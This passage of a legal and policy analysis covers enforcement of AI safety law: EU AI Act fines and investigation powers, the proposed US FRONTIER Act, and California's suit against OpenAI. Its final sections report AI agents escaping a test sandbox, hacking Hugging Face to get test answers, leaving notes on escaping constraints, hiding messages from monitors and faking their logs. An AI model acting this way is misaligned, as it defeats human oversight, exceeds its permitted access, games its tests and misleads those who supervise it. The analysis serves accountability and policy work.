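If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk instead of imposing a fine. The provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and take no further action. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a preliminary finding of infringement. For a company that earns billions from each new model, a few months' delay in Europe may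 well be a greater threat than the fine.

A fine requires formal proceedings. Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it gets at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft had allowed only 14, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The reply cannot exceed 50 pages, although annexes of evidence don't count. (The regulation also prescribes 12-point type and single spacing.)

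The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Normally only named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the full file, and they cannot pass it on to the company. This protects rivals and evaluators who supply evidence, but it may also prevent the engineers who know the safeguard best from reading all the evidence against it.

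The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the violation is continuing, the period starts when the violation ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed without finding a violation if it learns that it relied on misleading information, so a provider that lied to get its case closed is less secure than one that persuaded the Commission honestly.

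### The 2026 amendments and daily payments

Many of the largest AI companies make both a model and the products built on it. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act so that the AI Office alone supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities still supervise some sensitive uses of these systems, including in critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

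Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the official text of Articles 75a to 75d, which set out the new powers. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only within the Union, and the main American AI companies keep most of their engineers elsewhere. The AI Office can also order a company to keep relevant data and to grant access to its AI systems. If it finds a violation, it can recover the full cost of the investigation from the company.

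Article 75b lets a company under investigation offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. Breaking a binding commitment falls into the 3% tier, even if the company has broken no other rule. Article 75c also places in the 3% tier an infringement of any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions that Article 99 does not list. The AI Office must send the company preliminary findings before deciding. Article 75d gives the company rights of defence and access to the file, and protects business secrets. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the names of the companies and any penalties.

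Article 75c also allows periodic penalty payments, which build up daily until a company answers a formal demand for information, admits inspectors, keeps its commitments or obeys a decision. The daily maximum is 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. Read literally, this could mean 5% of annual turnover every day, or €2.5 billion a day for the company in the table. The more plausible reading is 5% of an average day's turnover. That company takes in about €137 million a day, so it would owe up to €6.8 million for each day of delay and would reach €1.5 billion after about seven months.

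This power clearly covers AI systems, but it is less clear whether it covers models. Article 101, as the European Commission publishes it, mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount, but does not state when the Commission can impose one or at what rate. The implementing regulation mentions the payments only in its rules on time limits. A model provider that refuses to hand over its test results therefore faces a possible fine at the end of proceedings, but no obvious daily charge in the meantime. The AI Office might avoid this problem by demanding the same material as part of an investigation into the provider's chatbot.

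The AI Office can make a "simple request" about an AI system, which the company may decline to answer, or issue a decision that obliges the company to reply. Only a decision can lead to daily payments, but a company that answers a simple request must do so truthfully or risk a fine in the 1% tier.

### What signing the Code of Practice protects against

The AI Act describes the duties of model providers in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025, adds detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs the code can use it to show how it complies with the Act, while providers that don't sign must use other adequate means to show that they comply.

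Signing the Code of Practice can make an investigation easier, because a company can refer officials to measures they already recognise, when it might otherwise have to persuade them that its own methods are good enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the Code's three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and saw the supervision first-hand.

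A provider that follows an official European technical standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Signing the code creates no such presumption, and a signature does not show whether the provider kept its promises.

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The Act does not specify that these commitments can only reduce the amount. Lawyers will present them as a reason for a discount, and they should be one for a company that made a serious effort to comply. But if a company signed a promise to test for loss of control and then skipped the test, the signature makes negligence easier to prove, because the company can hardly argue that it didn't know the test was expected.

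The code also does not excuse misleading answers to the Commission or protect a company from other laws, such as the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission has investigated the chatbot Grok. California can hold a company to the same documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both the EU code and SB 53, so the missing risk tiers could expose the company to enforcement by both the Commission and California.

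The larger weakness is that the Commission gets most of its information from the companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' "self-declarations". The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to do much of this, but it lacks a routine check like the yearly audit in Illinois. Until it evaluates a model, its best chance of learning about a false declaration is probably through the AI Office's whistleblower and complaint tools.

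### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

The most serious inquiry concerns the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a similar incident at Anthropic, in which a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Drawing on Euronews's coverage, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people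 use the models. Uuk wrote that the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said more cautiously that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had announced no formal proceedings, preliminary findings or fines against a model provider under the Act. That is little enforcement, but four months is a short time for a regulator that must gather evidence, send its findings and wait for a reply.

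The companies have a substantial legal defence because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers escapes from a test environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

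The Commission's case looks stronger if it focuses on what the company did after the escape. Once a company releases a model, it must assess and reduce that model's systemic risks, and an escape during testing is relevant evidence. If the company released the model, or a closely related one, without taking the escape into account, the violation would be the inadequate assessment of a product on the market, and the exemption would be much less help to the company. If the company never released the model or anything like it, the Commission would have to argue that the Act applies inside the laboratory, which is harder to reconcile with the exemption.

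The Commission could also try to fine a company for a misleading answer about an escape, even if the escape itself turned out to be exempt. The company would probably argue that the Commission had no power to ask, but that argument would be stronger if the company had refused to answer.

### Fines for misleading the Commission about mergers

The Commission has previously punished companies for giving misleading answers in merger reviews. The EU Merger Regulation allows a fine of up to 1% of turnover when a company intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect or misleading information. This rule has the same percentage as the lowest tier in Article 99 and the same requirement of intent or negligence as Article 101.

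In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for a false statement about its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It concluded that the company had been "at least negligent", so it did not have to prove a plan to deceive. The merger approval stood because the false statement had not changed the outcome.

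The Commission fined General Electric €52 million in 2019 over its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades. GE had stated that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing one. The Commission then learned from a third party that GE was offering customers a turbine with twice the output. GE withdrew its filing and submitted a corrected one within two weeks, but the Commission still imposed the fine, for which negligence was again enough.

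Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, had to sell part of its business before Merck could take it over in 2015. It failed to disclose a research project closely linked to that part, which kept the project out of the sale. The Commission fined it €7.5 million in 2021 for three infringements. A company is less likely to leave a valuable project out of a sale by accident than to describe a technical capability carelessly, so intent is easier to believe here than in the other two cases. Yet this fine was by far the smallest of the three, no doubt partly because Sigma-Aldrich was a much smaller company.

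Negligence should be at least as easy to prove against an AI provider that misreports its own test results, provided the Commission can obtain the results. In the Facebook and GE cases, the Commission had help from outside the review, from a public announcement and a third party's information, but a rigged filter may never lead to either.

The fines were also small for companies of this size. Facebook's was about 0.4% of its turnover in the previous year, and GE's was about 0.05%. At the same percentages, the AI provider with a turnover of €50 billion would be fined roughly €220 million or €25 million, compared with a maximum of €1.5 billion.

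## The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US federal law

The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would replace much of SB 53 and the laws modeled on it with a single federal law. It copies many of their duties but calculates penalties by the day and requires outside experts to judge whether the largest providers' safety frameworks are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

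Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors are still rewriting it. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. Some of the July provisions may therefore already be out of date.

### Three sizes of developer

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) imposes some basic duties on every developer above SB 53's computing threshold and adds more for bigger companies. Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it.

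| Tier | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

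A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole, because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything. Such a company would not count as large, so it would not need a safety framework. King would move a company up if it met either test. He also objects that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even though developers may learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

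The bill's incident rules are stricter than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and loss of control of a model would count even if nobody got hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

### Compliance and adequacy

A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The rules on the auditor's independence match those in Illinois. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence, and would not have to judge whether the framework was any good.

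For very large developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would do that job. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these verifiers. The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which could see unredacted records and question staff. The verifier would have to send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before the government saw it.

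The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a "post-assessment report" with the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

The verifier must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. This standard could be permissive. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes on a simple expected-value reading. Under that reading, developers may accept more danger from more useful models. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, and the Under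 Secretary could set stricter assessment rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had called SB 53 inadequate as a national standard. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, argues that the FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether a dangerous model is worth releasing, when they have a strong incentive to release it. The verifier provides some check, but the developer does not need its approval before a release.

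The bill also has no clear penalty for having an inadequate framework. A very large developer can owe a penalty for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or misreporting its findings. But if the verifier finds the framework inadequate, and the developer accurately reports that it disagrees and will change nothing, the developer has not clearly committed any listed violation. It would have to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report, which could be embarrassing, and the Under Secretary could write regulations that require corrective action.

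Those regulations must also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would discourage the vague promises that SB 53 rewards. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that frameworks must meet these requirements. However, the penalty is for violating the clause that requires developers to write a framework, and that clause does not mention the minimum requirements. A provider could therefore argue that it owes no penalty for a framework that falls short of them.

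The list of punishable verification breaches has a similar problem. It omits the duties to keep records and to give the government unredacted reports, yet it includes a subsection that imposes no duties on developers. This looks like a lettering mistake, but a court might hesitate to correct it in order to impose a penalty.

### What 30 days would cost

The bill expressly makes each day of a continuing violation a separate violation, which none of the three state penalty clauses does. A single breach that lasted 30 days would cost:

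| Breach | Penalty per day | Total for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, framework, audit or incident duties | Up to $1 million | Up to $30 million |
| Listed verification duties | Up to $1 million | Up to $30 million |
| Missing registration, false registration information or an unpaid fee | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| An emergency order | Up to $10 million | Up to $300 million |

If the pathogen filter from the earlier example stayed off on three models for 40 days, the maximum penalty under California law could be as low as $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum would be at least $40 million. It would be $120 million if the court also counted each model separately, but the bill doesn't settle whether it should.

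Counting violations by the day helps the enforcer less with false statements than with omissions. If a developer leaves a required test result out of a report, the violation continues until it publishes the result. If it publishes a false result, its lawyers can argue that it made the statement on only one day and owes at most $1 million. The enforcer would reply that the false result misleads readers for as long as it stays online. The enforcer could also charge the developer with omitting the true result, a violation that continues each day the result is missing.

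Even with daily counting, the penalties could take a long time to matter to a very large company. For a provider with a turnover of $50 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. Penalties for one violation at $1 million a day would take more than four years to reach that amount, while those for breaching an emergency order would take 150 days.

The US Attorney General could sue for these penalties. Any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports could also sue, except over breaches of an emergency order. This gives the bill more potential enforcers than SB 53 has, and because they must go to court, it avoids the jury problem that defeated the SEC in Jarkesy. But a state could not start a case over violations covered by a pending federal lawsuit, and a later federal lawsuit would pause the state's case. The federal government might therefore protect a company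 by suing it and settling cheaply.

### False statements

The bill sets a different test for each kind of document.

| Document | What the bill prohibits | Knowledge requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's transparency report | Inaccurate statement or false impression about a required topic | Knowing, with an exception for reasonable good-faith statements | Up to $1 million per violation, per day if continuing |
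| Very large developer's post-assessment report | Material misrepresentation or omission | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation, per day if continuing |
| Large developer's registration | False information | None stated | $10,000 per day |
| Verifier's report or opinion | Material misrepresentation or omission | Knowing | No fine, but possible loss of licence |

The good-faith exception for transparency reports adds almost nothing, because the FRONTIER Act already requires that the developer know the statement is false, and a developer can hardly make such a statement in good faith. The same exception matters in California because SB 53 has no separate knowledge requirement. The executive in the earlier example, who vouched for a filter without asking for the test results, probably broke California's rule. The executive probably did not violate the FRONTIER Act, even if the statement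 appeared in a transparency report, because the executive did not know it was false. The federal rule does not apply if the statement appeared in a blog post.

The rule for post-assessment reports is much tougher because the enforcer need not show that the company knew a statement was false, though the falsehood must be material, meaning important enough to matter. A court might read a fault requirement into "misrepresentation". If courts don't, a very large developer would need to check this report more carefully than anything else it files.

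The bill treats verifiers more leniently than developers. A verifier's lead partner must certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material. If the partner knowingly lies, the verifier breaks the law, but the clause that imposes fines covers only developers. The Under Secretary can revoke the verifier's licence. The bill is more lenient still towards the yearly compliance auditors, who also sign a certification but have no licence to lose and are not specifically banned from lying.

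### The verifiers' immunity

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by "willful misconduct", and they would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. If a model carried out a cyberattack that cost a company $2 billion but injured nobody, the company could recover nothing from the verifier, even if the verifier had deliberately hidden the weakness.

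The best argument for immunity is that nobody may want to be a verifier without it. A catastrophe under the bill can mean more than $1 billion in property damage, so one honest mistake could bankrupt a small testing firm. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one able to take clients, so if nobody applied, the main safeguard would go unused. The June draft of the bill also had a liability shield, according to the privacy association IAPP.

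ARI accepts part of this argument. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's proposal for a rival federal system, would have government examiners check every covered developer from the start. Private verifiers could have limited protection while the government was examining the same risks, but they would lose it as developers and the public came to depend on them. ARI fears "a robust IVO market that enjoys immunity from its own negligent conduct". The FRONTIER Act does not provide for government examiners to work alongside the verifiers, so the verifiers would have immunity in the situation where ARI thinks it is most dangerous.

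Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, they would be accountable mostly through their licences. A verifier must lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protections, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Losing the licence is a serious threat to a firm with no other business. King adds that competition will reward good verifiers, because developers will avoid any with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but developers may also avoid verifiers with a reputation for being strict.

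ARI would reduce that temptation by passing fees through a fund that the regulator controls, rotating verifiers and capping the share of a verifier's income that comes from one developer. The case for immunity is much weaker for deliberate lies than for honest mistakes. Congress could protect verifiers from ruinous damages and still fine them for knowing falsehoods. Such fines would not deter an honest firm from applying.

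### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, without notice if the danger was too urgent to give it. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed.

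The bill comes closest to a rule against defeating a safety measure in a clause on how far an order about a model extends. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any version of the model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it, and any later model trained largely on its outputs. These are fairly ordinary ways to reproduce a model's abilities under a new name. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps get around it. Willful violations could carry up to ten years in prison, in addition to the civil penalty.

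The power is broad because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A material risk from a model already in use could arguably always count as present. A developer could get an expedited hearing at the Commerce Department, but it could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. If it ignored the order for all 45 days, it would risk a penalty of $450 million. ARI's proposal would involve courts much earlier, since an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

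The bill would also restrain the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

### Which state laws would survive

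Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law, would last three years. King writes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

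The act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, or incident reports. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. California might argue that its obligations are not "new" because they existed before Congress acted. But the ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, and the sponsors' summary both suggest that the act covers existing laws too.

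The bill would leave in place general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could still bring consumer-protection cases like the one it has filed against OpenAI. States could also regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI systems. California's protection for whistleblowers may also survive, since it does not clearly fall under any preempted subject. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but it does not protect employees who do so, and ARI objects that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

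Timing is a more immediate problem. If the July text became law on 1 January 2027, California could lose the power to enforce SB 53 that day, but developers' federal duty to publish and follow a safety framework would not start until January 2028. Transparency reports would be compulsory immediately, but for that year a provider could break its own framework without owing a penalty under either law. Rules for licensing verifiers would be due by the end of June 2027, so the first compulsory assessments would probably come no earlier than mid-2028.

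This criticism appears even in Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill, where the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asks that state laws stay in force until their replacements are ready. This change would be easy to make, and the case for it is strong.

Supporters argue that developers need one set of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement quotes a cosponsor, Scott Peters, on the dangers of a "fifty-state" patchwork. So far, three states have laws, and these mostly match. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That criticism still applies to the subjects the FRONTIER Act covers. ARI would let a developer satisfy state law by following an equally protective federal rule, but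 states could demand more, and the whole federal system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Support, rivals and prospects

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had considered the draft harmful overall, called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but said it still had flaws and would be difficult to pass.

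The Hugging Face hack added pressure to act and produced at least one competing proposal, a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models and sought a committee session in September to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). ARI expected the Senate Commerce Committee to consider frontier AI legislation, and reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for a federal law.

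The House was slower. On 16 September, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced that she and Rep. Don Beyer were urging House leaders to move on AI. A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. No vote on the FRONTIER Act is publicly known as of early December. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

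## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and other cases under consumer law

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the hack of Hugging Face, accusing the company of breaking its own safety promises. Although the accusation resembles a claim under SB 53, he sued under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply outside the AI industry. The Federal Trade Commission and several other states have used general laws too. Such laws cover conduct that SB 53 does not, but they give companies less notice of what they must do.

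### The July attack

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the researchers had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in OpenAI's public products and relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. They escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

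Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own test until some days later, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was small, which matters much more under SB 53 than under the laws Bonta chose.

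### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It mainly alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI had said that its monitoring was robust and that its sandboxes were strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage. According to the state, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

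The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, the state alleges, for example, that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

Attorneys general from other states had raised similar concerns in August. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned the company that it may have violated consumer-protection law and cited press reports of earlier warning signs. According to one report, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. According to others, monitoring systems had been disconnected during tests. The dates of these events could decide much of the case, because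 a company that promises constant oversight in good faith is in a better position than one that repeats the promise after its staff have found the monitoring disconnected.

OpenAI could argue that its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which is hardly an ordinary means of getting past a safeguard. But the company was testing whether these models could carry out difficult attacks, and the state alleges that OpenAI knew they could find new vulnerabilities. A sandbox that blocks only attacks through known flaws is a poor choice for such models. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" for much the same reason.

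OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The gap looks bad but doesn't prove deception, since some of the other incidents may have been trivial and the two totals may use different definitions. The gap would be more damaging if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a full list, because a disclosure can be accurate but still mislead by being incomplete.

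The parties also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction.

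Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the hack, but their report cannot replace the missing documents. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Their access also covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

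Under the EU's AI Act, an incomplete answer to the Commission can itself lead to a fine. The two laws in Bonta's complaint contain no such penalty, and a California agency has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena that goes unanswered. A lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other under a judge's supervision.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him as saying OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July. It had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In August, it had promised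 more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes. This helps OpenAI argue that the problem is hard, but it is a weak answer to a charge of deception, which depends on what each company told the public. The new safeguards help OpenAI more in opposing an injunction. In the Spectrum case over coffeemakers, the government had to show that future violations were reasonably likely, and California's courts look for a threat that the conduct will continue or recur. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by early December.

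### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and each adjective is a separate ground for a claim.

A practice is "unlawful" if it violates almost any other law, and the state can then enforce that other law through this one. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described a private suit that used this ground to allege that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. The firm called this and similar cases "untested theories".

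"Unfair" is the vaguest ground. California's courts have used several standards for it, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge who applied that standard to OpenAI would have to decide how much danger to outsiders is acceptable in a test that may also help the company make its models safer.

"Fraudulent" has a wider meaning under the Unfair Competition Law than in ordinary fraud. The state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but it does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. Unlike SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law has no exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so OpenAI could still be penalized for them.

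OpenAI may argue that describing its laboratory practices is not advertising. Nike argued something similar in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after an activist sued over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that such statements could be commercial speech, because the company had made them about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. OpenAI's assurances about testing seem fairly close to Nike's statements. OpenAI has a better chance of defending its vaguer language, since "robust" monitoring may be too imprecise to prove false, whereas "constant" oversight is a factual claim.

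### Public nuisance

A public nuisance, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The remedy is abatement: the defendant must remove the hazard or pay for its removal. There is no civil penalty for the nuisance itself, but abatement can cost far more than one. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

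The paint companies were liable because they knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. That is probably why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing its models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the state says go back nearly a decade, help show that it knew of the risk.

The state must also show that there is still something to abate, because the attack on Hugging Face has ended. The complaint therefore describes it as one of many incidents and alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. Even so, a court may doubt that safety from a company's software experiments is the kind of shared right that nuisance law protects. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend that state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioids and threw out a $465 million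 judgment against Johnson & Johnson. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, which have been more receptive to such claims.

### What $2,500 per violation adds up to

The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's ceiling is 400 times as high. The smaller penalty could still produce the larger total, depending on what a court counts as a violation. The table assumes that both defendants are liable for every violation, and its numbers of statements and customers are invented.

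| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading public statement | 20 | $100,000 |
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

Counting agents would be odd, because the violation is a business practice and OpenAI did not decide separately to send each agent. Courts more conventionally count people or communications. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted deceptive communications, such as brochures, and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each.

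The penalties are mandatory for each act of unfair competition, as the California Attorney General's *People v. Hyundai* complaint states, but $2,500 is the maximum for each. A judge who counted a million customers could charge each of the two defendants $10 per customer, for a total of $20 million. The law tells judges to consider, among other things, how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant is worth. The result is very hard to predict, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably advise it to prepare for anything from a trivial sum to one of the largest consumer penalties in the state's history.

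Bonta is also seeking restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. It would be hard to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from unsafe testing, especially since the models involved were experimental.

### Why Bonta did not sue under SB 53

SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's title or introduction. The law's duty to report critical safety incidents fit the hack poorly. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

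Because nobody was hurt, only the category for deceptive models could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it far from clear that the hack met all of that category's conditions. The evidence of deception has since become stronger, because METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But the deception must also show an increased catastrophic risk, which is still hard for the state to prove. The break-in exposed five datasets, which is far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, although one can argue that the same abilities could cause both.

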